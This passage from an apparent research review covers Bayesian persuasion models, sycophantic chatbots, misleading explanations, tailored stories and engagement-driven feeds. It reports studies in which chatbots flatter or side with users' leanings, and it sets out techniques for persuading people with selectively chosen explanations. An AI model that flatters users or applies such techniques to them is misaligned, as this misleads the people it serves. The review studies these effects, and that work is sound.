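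*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment on decisions, in which 1,500 participants each did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and in some tasks they then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, but it moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no chat. The derivation might lead one to expect the opposite. A version prompted to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

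The two results are compatible because the chatbot in the derivation provides no information about the truth, while a chatbot that offers 63% more arguments for one side still gives nearly four in ten of its arguments to the other. Talking to the second chatbot made participants more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

### Misplaced trust or biased reasoning

Conlon and Schwardmann cite the number-rule experiment as evidence that using AI may heighten confirmation bias. But the user in Batista and Griffiths' derivation is a naive Bayesian, whose only mistake is to trust the chatbot's choice of examples. Either naive Bayesians or people with confirmation bias could have produced the results.

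A user is 67% sure that the rule is "multiples of four" when she receives the number 8. If she thinks the 8 is a random draw from the real rule, Bayesian updating raises her confidence to 80%. A second user starts with the same confidence but knows that the chatbot picked 8 to suit her guess. She would have received a multiple of four under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should stay at 67%. If she treats the 8 as support anyway and moves to 80%, she has reasoned badly. Both users then report the same confidence, and both fail to find the rule.

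Telling the first user how the chatbot picks its examples would solve her problem, as it largely did for the informed users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, but it would not help the second user, who already knows. A developer who tested only simulated users of the first kind could therefore conclude that a disclosure notice makes a sycophantic chatbot safe.

More data of the same sort wouldn't settle the question. Shmaya and Yariv (2016) prove in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* that any behavior is consistent with standard updating if researchers put no restrictions on what participants believe about an experiment's design. Wason's task has a related ambiguity. *Failing to Falsify* notes later work arguing that people who test only sequences that fit their guess aren't necessarily showing confirmation bias.

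### Telling people how the chatbot chooses

An experimenter can limit what participants believe about the chatbot by explaining how it chooses its examples and checking that they have understood. Two groups would get the same confirming examples, but only the second would first be told that the chatbot picks examples that fit their guess. If misplaced trust is the whole problem, only the first group should become more confident.

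If the second group also becomes more confident, its members may be favoring evidence for their own view, or they may be treating any examples they see as a fair sample. A third group could distinguish these explanations. Its members would all have guessed "even numbers" but would receive only multiples of four, and they would be told that the chatbot picked these numbers to fit a stranger's guess.

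| User | No explanation | Examples fit her own guess, and she knows it | Examples fit a stranger's guess, and she knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with misplaced trust | More confident | No change | No change |
| Person who ignores selection | More confident | More confident | Moves toward the stranger's guess |
| Person with confirmation bias | More confident | More confident | Little or no change |

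Earlier experiments show that people can take into account how examples were selected. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* reports that Xu and Tenenbaum gave learners matching examples of a new word from either a knowledgeable or a naive source, and the learners tended to generalize from them differently. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) asked 184 people questions such as how likely it was that all mammals had a property shared by rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. The similarity of these animals suggests that the property is confined to a narrow group if someone picked them to show the variety of creatures that have it, but much less so if a student found them by opening a book at random. As the Bayesian model predicts, participants who were told that the examples were picked to show variety gave lower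 ratings, averaging 4.33 out of 7 over all the test questions, against 5.23 for those told that the examples were found at random. But the sources in both studies were either helpful or arbitrary, and none was trying to please the learner.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested a source that selected information to match the participant's first guess. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. They then saw the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and others only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

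In one task, people who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. They could infer that the two hidden numbers were below 100, and so 70 on average, which gives an estimate of 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The mean answer was 119.4, compared with 109.8 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number.

Misplaced trust can't explain this error, because the participants knew how the source worked. Confirmation bias doesn't fit well either, since many people made the same mistake when the computer hid numbers at random. A reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the error by about half, so Enke concluded that people often don't think of them.

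Warnings about real chatbots have given less clear results. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it, but didn't significantly reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship. This is only weak evidence against misplaced trust as the whole explanation. The banner didn't include how often the chatbot flattered people, and by the study's own criteria the results for this label neither establish nor rule out a meaningful reduction in influence. More specific information may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics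 during the conversation cut the average shift in belief from 15.3 points to 3.3 on a 100-point scale.

Averages in such studies can also hide differences between people. Of Enke's participants who followed a stable rule, 87% either made the full Bayesian correction or ignored the hidden numbers completely. If chatbot users divide in the same way, a simulated user who makes half the correction would match the average but resemble very few real users. Simulating both kinds of user would lead us to expect that explaining how the chatbot picks its examples protects some people fully and others hardly at all.

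## Persuading with a new explanation of data the user already has

The senders in the previous sections influenced users by choosing what information reached them. A sender can also influence users by offering a new explanation of information they already have. For example, a real-estate agent might tell buyers who already know the house prices in a neighborhood that the houses are expensive because of the schools. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call this model persuasion and work out how far it can move a user's beliefs.

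### Choosing an explanation by its fit

In their theory, an explanation is a likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data in each possible state of the world. The user has a prior over the states and a default explanation that she would use if left alone. The sender sees the same data and proposes another explanation. The user then takes three steps.

1. She calculates how well each explanation fits the data.
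2. She adopts the explanation with the better fit and drops the other.
3. She applies Bayes' rule with the adopted explanation and picks the best action.

Fit is the probability that an explanation gives to the data, averaged over the states according to the user's prior:

fit = sum over states of (prior probability of the state × probability of the data in that state)

In the main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially regards every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. By default she assumes, correctly, that a single success rate applies to all the startups, which gives the sixth a 57% chance of success. The sender argues that "this time is different" because the success rate changed after the second startup, so only the last three count. This explanation raises the forecast to 80%.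 Two failures followed by three successes have a probability of 8.3% under the sender's explanation and 1.7% under the true one, so the investor adopts the sender's.

The third step is ordinary Bayesian updating, but the second is not. A full Bayesian would have a prior over explanations as well as states. After seeing the data, she would keep every explanation, weighted by its prior probability times its fit. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that their user behaves like someone who gives equal prior weight to the explanations she has heard and none to the rest, and then uses only the most probable one.

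Suppose the investor in the example were a full Bayesian who had given half of her prior to a constant success rate and split the other half equally among the four possible dates for a change. After seeing the record, she would forecast 70%. If she had given the constant rate 90% of her prior, she would forecast 61%. In either case the sender's proposal would have no effect, because her prior already included it.

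The user in the theory also ignores that the sender chose the explanation after seeing the data. With four possible dates for a change, the sender has four chances to find one that fits well by luck. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare this to the trouble social scientists have correcting for data mining.

### The trade-off between fit and movement

The user's insistence on a good fit limits what the sender can achieve. By Bayes' rule, her belief in a state after adopting an explanation is:

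belief = prior × probability of the data in that state ÷ fit

The probability of the data can't be more than 1, so the belief can't be more than the prior divided by the fit. The sender's explanation must also fit at least as well as the one it has to beat. Therefore:

belief ≤ prior ÷ fit of the rival explanation

Suppose a juror thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a defendant is guilty, and her default explanation of the evidence has a fit of 0.4. No explanation she would adopt can raise her belief in guilt above 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. A prosecutor can reach this limit by proposing that the evidence was certain to turn up if the defendant is guilty and had a 1/7 chance of turning up if he is innocent. If the default had a fit of only 0.2, the formula would give 1.5, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The prosecutor could then propose that such evidence always turns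 up against the guilty and never against the innocent. That explanation has a fit of 0.3, so the juror would adopt it and become certain of guilt.

In the earlier courtroom example, the same inequality limited how often the investigation could return "guilty" and still persuade the judge to convict. Here the explanation only has to imply that the evidence was likely, even if it was actually unlikely.

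Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the limit to Pat, who will invest in a mutual fund if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. His prior is 20%. He believes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones had high returns last year. This explanation has a fit of 35%, and seeing that the fund had high returns raises his belief to 43%. A broker who claims that all good funds and no bad ones had high returns will fail, because this explanation has a fit of only 20%. But the broker can claim that all good funds and about 19% of bad ones had high returns. This fits as well as Pat's default explanation and raises his belief to 57%, so he invests. If Pat's prior were 10%, the limit would be 33%, and no explanation could get him to invest.

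This limit requires the user to have a prior that the sender can't change. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a sender who can also propose the prior can induce any belief, by proposing the desired belief as the prior and saying that the data were inevitable. They suggest that this may happen when people haven't thought enough about a question to have a real prior.

### Separating information from framing

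Suppose Pat's default explanation is correct. Of 100 funds, 20 are good and 80 are bad, and 15 of the good funds and 20 of the bad ones had high returns. Without the broker, Pat invests in none of them and is right about the 80 bad ones. With the broker, he invests in the 35 funds with high returns and is right about only 75 of the 100. The judge avoided this kind of loss because she interpreted the prosecutor's evidence correctly.

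But a new explanation can also help a user whose default is poor. The appendix therefore splits the average effect of persuasion on the user into two parts:

total effect = (result with the true explanation − result with the default) + (result with the sender's explanation − result with the true explanation)

The first bracket is the information part, which is never negative. The second is the framing part, which is never positive if the sender could have persuaded the user to adopt the true explanation. It can be positive when the default explanation fits better than the true one, perhaps because the user has already overfitted the data.

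For example, suppose a clinic earns money from treatments and explains test results to 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill.

| Test result | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20 | 5 |
| Borderline | 8 | 15 |
| Negative | 2 | 50 |

Without an explanation, the patients can't make sense of the results and all decline treatment, which is right for 70 of them. With the true explanation, only those with positive results would accept treatment, and 85 would choose correctly. The clinic persuades the patients with borderline results to accept it too, which leaves 78 correct choices. The information adds 15 correct choices and the framing removes 7, for a net gain of 8. A test that compared the clinic's explanation only with no explanation would show the net gain but miss the loss from framing.

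### Why the truth protects poorly when data are noisy

The sender persuaded the investor even though she already had the true explanation. This is most likely to happen when the data are largely random. Any particular long sequence of chance events is improbable under the true explanation, so it has a low fit and the limit on belief is loose. If the investor were willing to consider any explanation, the sender could raise her forecast for the sixth startup to 99%.

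Technical analysts, for example, look for patterns in past stock prices, such as a "support" level, where buyers supposedly step in and stop a fall, and a "resistance" level, where sellers stop a rise. Schwartzstein and Sunderam applied this explanation to Amazon's share price in January 2019. It fitted four times as well as a random walk, in which past prices don't help predict whether the price will rise or fall next. The analyst has the advantage of choosing the levels after seeing the prices. A second analyst used the same month's prices to recommend betting against the stock.

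They also examined *Good to Great*, a business book in which Jim Collins picked 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, then looked for what they had in common. Over the 30 years of returns that Collins studied, the explanation that these companies had "made the leap" fitted eight times as well as the explanation that their average return had never changed. With nearly 20 more years of data, the leap explanation fits 25% worse than the no-change one.

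Whether a longer record protects the user depends on whether its meaning is open to dispute. In the appendix's simulations, the data are coin flips, and the sender can propose that only the most recent flips count and choose how many. On average, the sender inflated the user's estimate of the probability of heads more when the record was longer, because a longer record contains more lucky streaks to choose from. If the sender could discard only the first one, two or three flips, the effect would fade as the record grew. Adding data that the user will interpret in only one way also restricts the sender.

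### Competing senders and private messages

Adding a second sender with the opposite aim can leave the user no closer to the truth. Either sender can propose that the data were inevitable whatever the state of the world. This explanation has a fit of 1, the highest possible, and leaves the user's belief at the prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that two senders with opposite aims always bring the user back to her prior if she will consider any explanation. The investor would forecast a 50% chance of success, as if she had never seen the record. A jury that heard skilled lawyers on both sides would reach the same verdict as it would have without the disputed evidence. In the coin simulations, where the senders could choose only among a few explanations, competition moved beliefs only part of the way to the prior.

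Competition also puts an honest sender at a disadvantage. If an adviser offers the true explanation, an opponent can raise the investor's forecast to 99%. The opponent can raise it to at most 76% if the adviser instead offers a false explanation that leads to the same correct beliefs but fits the record 29 times as well. By this reasoning, a climate scientist who admits that some variation in temperature is just noise gives up an advantage in the argument.

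Senders do better when they can speak to each user privately, because the best explanation depends on the user's prior and default. Suppose the broker also advises Oscar, whose prior is 40% and who thinks good and bad funds each have a 64% chance of high returns. To persuade Oscar, the broker has to propose that at least 40% of bad funds have high returns. If Pat adopted that explanation, he would put the chance of a good fund at no more than 38% and would not invest. No single public explanation persuades both users, but the broker can persuade each of them separately, as can a chatbot that talks to every user alone.

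### An explanation for every outcome

So far, the sender has known the data before proposing an explanation. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a sender who has to speak before knowing what data the user will see. This sender can offer several explanations at once, and the user adopts one of them depending on the data.

In one of Aina's examples, a financial adviser wants investors to expect the market to rise. Each investor has a private impression that the market has done well or badly, and thinks there is a 70% chance that it will rise. The adviser offers two explanations. Under "momentum", the market always rises after doing well and always falls after doing badly. Under "reversal", it always does the opposite.

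| Investor's impression of the past | Fit of momentum | Fit of reversal | Belief in a rise after adopting the better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Bad | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The investor becomes certain of a rise whether the past was good or bad. This breaks Bayes plausibility, because posteriors of 100% and 100% can't average to a prior of 70%. If a full Bayesian gave the two explanations equal prior weight, her belief in a rise would stay at 70% after either past. After a good past, for example, she would give momentum a weight of 70% and reversal 30%, so she would still put the chance of a rise at 70%.

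An adviser still can't always make a user certain after every possible outcome. Any one explanation's fits over all the possible outcomes must add up to 1. The user adopts the explanation that best fits the outcome she sees, so the fits of the adopted explanations must add up to at least 1. An explanation that raises a belief can fit no better than the prior divided by the new belief. If the investor's prior is 30%, an explanation that makes her certain of a rise can have a fit of at most 0.3. Two of these add up to only 0.6, so the adviser can't make her certain after both a good past and a bad one. If the adviser makes her certain after a bad past, the explanation for a good past needs a fit of at least 0.7 and can raise her belief only to 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 43%. With four possible outcomes, the fits could add up to 1.2, and the adviser could make her certain of a rise in every case.

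Offering the wrong set of explanations can backfire. An investor with a prior of 30% who hears the original pair will adopt the reversal explanation after a good past and the momentum explanation after a bad one, and will be certain of a fall in both cases. Aina shows that the same mechanism can polarize voters. Before an election, voters hear two explanations, one that the count is almost always accurate and another that it will be rigged against a candidate, Bob. Those who initially think there is a 70% chance that Bob is the rightful winner become more confident of it whatever the announced result (above 99% if he wins and 82% if he loses). Those who start at 30% end up below 1% in both cases.

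Aina finds a similar pattern in surveys from the 2020 US presidential election. Unfounded claims of rigging had circulated widely before the vote. After the result, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in confidence that their own vote was counted accurately grew from 10.9 to 51.7 percentage points. Aina calls this evidence suggestive. Supporters of a losing candidate usually lose some confidence in the count, but the gap in 2020 was much wider than in earlier elections.

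### Which explanations people adopt

These results depend on the assumption that people adopt whichever explanation fits the data best. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested this assumption with pairs of participants playing an adviser and an investor. Both saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years, and knew that its chief executive had changed at some point. The adviser sent a message that stated the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. The investor then estimated the current success rate. Some advisers earned more if this estimate was high, others if it was low, and others if it was accurate. Investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

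In an illustration from the paper, the new executive really took over in year 6, and the success rate since then is 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate could claim that the change happened in year 3, so that the period includes more good years, and put the success rate at 72%. The adviser could then lower the old executive's success rate from 66% to 33%. The investor doesn't need that figure, but it makes the whole message fit the record better.

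Investors ended up further from the truth when their adviser had a conflicting interest than when the adviser had an interest in accuracy, even when everyone knew that the adviser had only public information. Messages that fitted the data better moved investors more. Advisers seemed to anticipate this, since they adjusted the irrelevant parts of their messages to suit the data. When they competed with an explanation that fitted well, they improved their own fit and exaggerated less, as the trade-off predicts. Barron and Fries tried three changes to the set-up to protect investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

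In one round, investors saw the true process next to an adviser's version and chose the adviser's 49% of the time. Random choice would give about the same figure, so this result shows that investors couldn't pick out the truth, but not that they judged explanations by how well they fit the data. Other rounds provide better evidence that fit mattered. In those rounds, the experimenters varied the fit themselves, and investors were less likely to believe an explanation when it fit the data less well.

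Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, removed the persuader to study how people combine explanations. Two "robots" each proposed how to fill two bags, A and B, with six balls each, using purple and orange balls. Participants knew that each proposal was equally likely to be the one in use. A computer picked a bag and drew a ball from it. Participants saw the ball's color and the correctly calculated implications of each proposal for which bag it was. They then stated the probability that it was bag A.

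In an example from the paper, the first robot puts one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, and the second puts five in A and one in B. The answer then depends on how a participant weights the robots:

| Rule | Belief in bag A after a purple ball | Belief in bag A after an orange ball |
|---|---|---|
| Use the robot that fits better | 83% | 63% |
| Use the robot that fits worse | 25% | 17% |
| Weight both robots equally | 54% | 40% |
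| Weight the robots by Bayes' rule | 60% | 43% |

Across seven such tasks, about a third of the answers matched the robot that fitted better, 18% matched an equal weighting of both robots, 12% matched the robot that fitted worse and only 8% were Bayesian. More than 40% of participants used the same rule in all seven tasks. When participants saw both colors for the same pair of robots, half of the pairs of answers were on the same side of the starting probability of 50%, which Bayes' rule doesn't allow. Using the better-fitting robot remained the most common rule even when a third robot supplied the Bayesian answer.

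The best-fit rule was the most common rule in the experiment, but most answers didn't follow it. The task also favored Bayesian reasoning more than ordinary life does, since participants knew the prior probability of each explanation and didn't have to work out the explanations' implications. In a variant without these prior probabilities, the best-fit rule was still the most common.

### Making a causal claim look proven

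A more careful user might refuse to accept an explanation while others are still possible. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) shows that a sender can mislead this user too, even though the user knows the exact statistical relationships among all the variables she is aware of. The sender can't falsify data but can choose which further variables the user learns about.

In their example, people with MBAs tend to earn more. Suppose the degree has no effect, and that ability and social skills lead people both to get an MBA and to earn more. An employee who knows only about degrees and earnings can't tell whether the degree raises earnings or whether people with high earnings go on to take the degree.

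A business school then points out a third variable, job experience. Experience is unrelated to having an MBA in the population as a whole, but the two are related among people with the same earnings, because someone who earns a lot with little experience is more likely to have high ability, and so to have the degree. The employee can rule out that high earnings lead people to take an MBA, because experience raises earnings and would then be related to the degree in the whole population too. The only explanation left that uses the three variables she knows is that experience and the degree both raise earnings. Everything the school showed her was true, and her reasoning failed only because she didn't consider causes that nobody had mentioned.

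Her employer, who doesn't want to pay for a useless degree, has a harder job persuading her that the MBA has no effect on earnings. If he tells her only about ability, she will see that degrees and earnings are still related among people of equal ability, and she will keep believing in the effect. He has to name every common cause, which here includes social skills and could include many more. Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that a sender can often convince a careful user like her of a causal link by disclosing at most two well-chosen variables, if suitable ones exist. They also prove that nobody can persuade such a user that a real causal link runs backward. A naive user, who accepts any explanation consistent with the data, would have believed in the MBA's effect without being told about a third variable.

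### What a user with one fixed likelihood function misses

The Bayesian users in earlier sections each had a single likelihood function, which determined in advance what every message or observation would mean. A new explanation of old data does not change such a user's beliefs. An experimenter who tested the chatbot on this user could conclude that it had no influence, even though the same conversation would have persuaded Pat to invest. This user also could not become more confident of the same claim after every possible outcome, so the test would miss the effect of tailored explanations too.

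To include these risks, a designer has to give the user a default explanation, a set of other explanations the user will consider, and a rule for choosing or combining them. If the default fits the data perfectly, a user who adopts only the best-fitting explanation can't be persuaded, but one who averages over explanations can. If the default fits badly, the averaging user is better protected because she still gives the default some weight. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that when users demand a better fit from biased senders, they tend to respond less to all data, and misleading explanations can still persuade them.

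A language model playing the user can at least read a new explanation, but the experimenter doesn't know what rule it uses to accept or reject one. The experimenter can test this with the two-robot task, because its correct answers are known and each of the main rules predicts a different number. An experimenter could also run the same conversation twice with opposite outcomes in the data. If the simulated user becomes more confident of the same claim both times, the chatbot has exploited the way the user chooses explanations.

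## Feeds that maximize engagement among Bayesian users

A company that sells advertising mostly wants users to keep looking at its feed, the ranked list of posts or videos that an app shows each person. The company earns more when people click, share and stay, whatever they end up believing, whereas the senders in earlier sections wanted the user to believe or do something in particular. Critics worry that such feeds divide society by putting people in filter bubbles, where they see only a narrow range of content that matches their past choices or views.

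The worry combines three outcomes that can occur separately: people may consume a narrow range of items, they may see mainly what like-minded people post, and their beliefs about the same question may move further apart. For example, someone can watch only Westerns without becoming more extreme about anything, and two people who read the same newspaper can come to disagree more. All three outcomes can occur among Bayesian users, but for different reasons, and the feed isn't always the cause.

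### Narrow consumption without a recommender

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users who choose among many items, such as films, without knowing how much they will enjoy each one. The items sit on a circle, with more similar items closer together. After trying an item, a user learns how much she enjoyed it and updates her beliefs about the others by Bayes' rule. She then picks the untried item with the highest expected utility. Her tastes never change.

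The paper's small example has four items arranged in a circle. The user initially expects a value of 0 from each, with a variance (a measure of her uncertainty) of 1. She tries one and finds it is worth 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from each of its two neighbors and 0.125 from the item on the opposite side, so she tries a neighbor next. Each good experience keeps her in the same part of the circle.

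A bad experience can keep her there too. If the first item had been worth −0.5, she would expect −0.25 from its neighbors and −0.125 from the opposite item. A user who doesn't mind risk would choose the opposite item. But she has also learned more about the neighbors, whose variance has fallen to 0.75, than about the opposite item, whose variance is still 0.94. The model accounts for dislike of risk by subtracting half the variance, times a risk-aversion factor, from the expected value. If that factor is above 4/3, she chooses a neighbor even though she expects it to be slightly worse.

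Her consumption therefore narrows even without recommendations. Aridor and colleagues suggest this explains why film viewers in a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues watched increasingly similar films over time, even if they didn't follow recommendations.

Each item's value to a user is the sum of a personal part and a part that all users share. The simulated recommender knows the shared part, and the user does not. The recommender's information can therefore give the user a reason to try a distant item. After the good first experience, for example, she would cross the circle if this information raised her estimate of the opposite item by more than 0.125 and left her other estimates unchanged. But all users receive the same information about the shared part, so they tend to converge on the same items. Aridor and colleagues find that recommendations make each user's consumption more varied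 and different users' consumption more alike.

Some evidence from a real news site fits the first half of this result. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes a study that used a Dutch newspaper's data to compare editors' choices with several automatic methods. Personalized collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar readers chose, gave the greatest diversity of topics.

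The simulation can't show what a feed built to maximize engagement would do, because its recommender only passes on useful information. Its users are also shortsighted, whereas someone who planned ahead would sometimes try an unfamiliar item to inform later choices. Variety is a poor measure of welfare, since a user who has found what she likes has good reason to stay with it, and Aridor and colleagues find that more diverse consumption doesn't always go with higher welfare. They suggest judging a recommendation by how much better off the user is than she would have been with her own next choice, which requires data on what she believed beforehand. Without that data, researchers can't tell from clicks whether a user's beliefs changed, as in this simulation, or her tastes changed, as in the 2020 and 2022 recommender experiments.

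### Why unreliable articles get a like-minded audience

A platform also decides whose posts reach whom. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, ask which connections would maximize engagement if every user were Bayesian. They measure engagement by the share of users who pass an article on.

1. Each user has a prior on a political question, such as whether the right-wing or the left-wing candidate is better qualified.
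2. An article arrives. The user can see which side it takes and how reliable articles of its kind are, but not whether this one is truthful.
3. She works out by Bayes' rule how likely it is to be truthful, then shares, ignores or dislikes it. She gains from sharing truthful articles, and from having others share them again. She loses from sharing misinformation, and whenever someone dislikes what she shared. Disliking takes some effort but is rewarding if the article is misinformation.
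4. If she shares it, it goes to her connections, who face the same choice. The platform has chosen these connections, and users know how it does so.

Suppose that half of all articles of a certain kind are truthful. A truthful article favors the better candidate 80% of the time, and misinformation does so 20% of the time. A reader who is 80% sure that the right-wing candidate is better will give a right-wing article of this kind a 68% chance of being truthful, while a reader who is only 20% sure will give it 32%. Both are reasoning correctly, since an article that contradicts what you have good reason to believe is more likely to be wrong.

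Suppose the platform has 100 users, half like the first reader and half like the second. Each gains 1 from sharing a truthful article, loses 1 from sharing misinformation and loses 0.5 for each dislike they receive. The gain from further shares is too small to matter here. Disliking an article takes 0.6 in effort, and the user gains 1 if the article is misinformation. Before counting other people's reactions, a right-wing reader expects to gain 0.68 − 0.32, or 0.36, from sharing. A left-wing reader expects to gain 0.68 − 0.6, or 0.08, from disliking.

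If the right-wing readers are connected only to each other, nobody dislikes the article and all 50 share it. If each user is connected to one person from each side, a right-wing reader expects one dislike, which turns her gain of 0.36 into a loss of 0.14, so she ignores the article and it stops spreading. But when 90% of such articles are truthful, even left-wing readers are willing to share this one, because they think it has an 81% chance of being truthful.

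| Connections | Users who share if half of such articles are truthful | Users who share if 90% are truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Own side only | 50 | 50 |
| One from each side | 0 | 100 |

The platform therefore gets the most engagement by separating the two sides for the unreliable article and mixing them for the reliable one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Like-minded connections protect an article from criticism but limit how far it spreads. Below a certain level of reliability, protection matters more than reach, and the platform maximizes engagement by cutting all links between two opposed communities. Above that level, it connects everyone. The cut-off rises when society is more polarized or the content more divisive, so more articles end up in filter bubbles.

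This result requires a platform that can choose the whole network and ignores whether articles are true. In practice, users choose whom to follow, and writers choose how much effort to put into their posts. *Curation Algorithms and Filter Bubbles in Social Networks* (Berman and Katona, 2020) models these responses. With a fixed network, curation makes the content people consume more polarized. When users and writers can respond, the effect depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that filters perfectly by taste can create a filter bubble if quality takes little effort to produce. One that favors quality leads people to follow more accounts and lowers polarization.

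There is evidence of filter bubbles on Facebook, though not of this cause. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* describes a study that González-Bailón and colleagues carried out with Meta on the news that 208 million users saw. According to the survey, algorithmic curation made filter bubbles worse, and conservatives saw less varied news than liberals.

A filter bubble can leave everyone's beliefs about the underlying question unchanged. In the example, an article of the unreliable kind has a 50% chance of being right-wing whichever candidate is better. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the 50 people who share it learn nothing about the candidates. The reliable article moves both sides' beliefs in the same direction. It is 2.8 times as likely to be right-wing if the right-wing candidate is better, which raises the first reader's confidence from 80% to 92% and the second reader's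 from 20% to 42%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 50, even though the second reader trusts the article less.

### One feed and two ways of reading it

Whether seeing like-minded posts drives users' beliefs apart depends largely on whether they account for how the feed selects posts. Suppose that ten posts about a disputed claim appear each day, and each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth. The feed shows each user three posts that support the side she leans toward, when at least three exist. One user is 60% confident in the claim and another is 40% confident, and today each sees three posts for her own side.

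If both users are naive, each treats her three posts as a random sample. Each post multiplies the odds a user gives her own side by 1.5, so all three multiply them by about 3.4. The first user's confidence in the claim rises to 84% and the second's falls to 16%, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 67.

Informed users know how the feed selects posts. The chance that at least three posts out of ten support a given side is 99% if that side is right and 83% if it is wrong. Seeing three such posts therefore multiplies the odds that the side is right by only about 1.2, and the gap grows to 28 points. Informed users learn much more on days when fewer than three posts support their side. This happens on 17% of days for the user who leans the wrong way, compared with the 1% she would expect if she were right. Over many days this brings both informed users to the truth, although neither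 ever gets a balanced feed.

### When one report moves two people apart

Beliefs can also diverge when everyone sees the same thing and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose two users give a claim a 50% chance of being true, and then a source reports that it is true. One user thinks the source is right 80% of the time, so the report multiplies her odds by 4 and takes her to 80%. The other thinks it is right only 20% of the time, perhaps because she believes its owner wants to mislead people. For her, the report is 4 times as likely if the claim is false, so she moves to 20%.

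The two users don't need to be equally wrong about the source. If its reports are right 60% of the time, then 10 reports on a true claim will typically include 6 for it and 4 against. The first user ends up 94% sure the claim is true, and the second 94% sure it is false. More reports push them further apart, as long as each is certain of their own estimate of the source's accuracy. Users who were unsure could revise their estimates after learning whether some of its reports were correct.

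The two users here disagree about the source itself, unlike the two readers in the misinformation model. Those readers disagreed about whether an article was truthful only because they disagreed about the candidates. They agreed on how often truthful and false articles favor the better candidate, so they had the same likelihoods and their beliefs had to move in the same direction.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give a more general account. They represent a hypothesis, the data and other relevant factors as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. If the network contains only a yes-or-no hypothesis and the data, two people who agree on the likelihoods can't move in opposite directions. They can if the meaning of the data depends on something else they disagree about, such as the source's accuracy.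 Depending on the network, two people with opposing views may both become more confident in their views, both become less confident, or move in the same direction. In an experiment by Jern and colleagues, people tended to move in the directions this analysis predicts. So if two simulated users diverge after seeing the same report, an experimenter has to check what each believed about the source before concluding that either departed from Bayes' rule.

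### Predictable polarization

The two users could not have predicted which way they would move. Suppose they start out 60% and 40% confident in the claim. If the source supports it, they move apart, to 86% and 14%. If the source contradicts it, they change sides, to 27% and 73%. The first user estimates a 56% chance of hearing support, and her two possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average out to 60%. This is Bayes plausibility again, which means a standard Bayesian can never expect new evidence to make her more confident in a claim.

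Yet people can often predict how their opinions will change. A student leaving for a liberal college may expect to come home more liberal. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) argues that predictable changes like this can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure what her evidence supports.

One of his examples uses word puzzles. A coin toss determines whether someone sees a string of letters and blanks that can be completed to make a word (heads) or one that can't (tails). Suppose she finds half of the words that exist. If she is a standard Bayesian and knows this, she will be certain of heads after finding a word, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise, either there was no word or she missed it, and she will give heads a probability of 1/3. Weighted by how often each occurs, these probabilities average to 1/2.

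On Dorst's view, a word that she has overlooked still affects what it is rational for her to think. If she has missed a word, she may rightly have a vague sense that the letters fit and be more confident of heads than if there were no word. For instance, she might give heads 1/2 when she has missed a word and 1/3 when there is none. Her average confidence, including the times she finds a word, is then 54%, so she can expect the puzzle to make her more confident of heads. Dorst proves that a series of such steps can predictably polarize a person even though she should expect each one to make her more accurate. He also reports an experiment in which searching for words had the polarizing effect he predicted.

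A critic can say that someone who knows she tends to drift toward heads should lower her confidence until the drift disappears. Dorst can reply that she doesn't know which case she is in, and that a blanket correction would discard the information in her vague sense. This dispute matters for people but is easy to settle for a simulated user with exact likelihoods, who always knows what her evidence supports. If such a user drifts in a predictable direction, she either has a wrong belief about how the sender selects messages or doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

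### Making the user wait

Unlike the previous models, the one in *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) includes the time a user spends on the feed. A platform profits from the attention of a Bayesian user, who wants information for a decision and can leave whenever she likes. She can absorb only a limited amount of information at a time, and she could spend her time on something else. The platform knows her preferences and chooses everything she sees.

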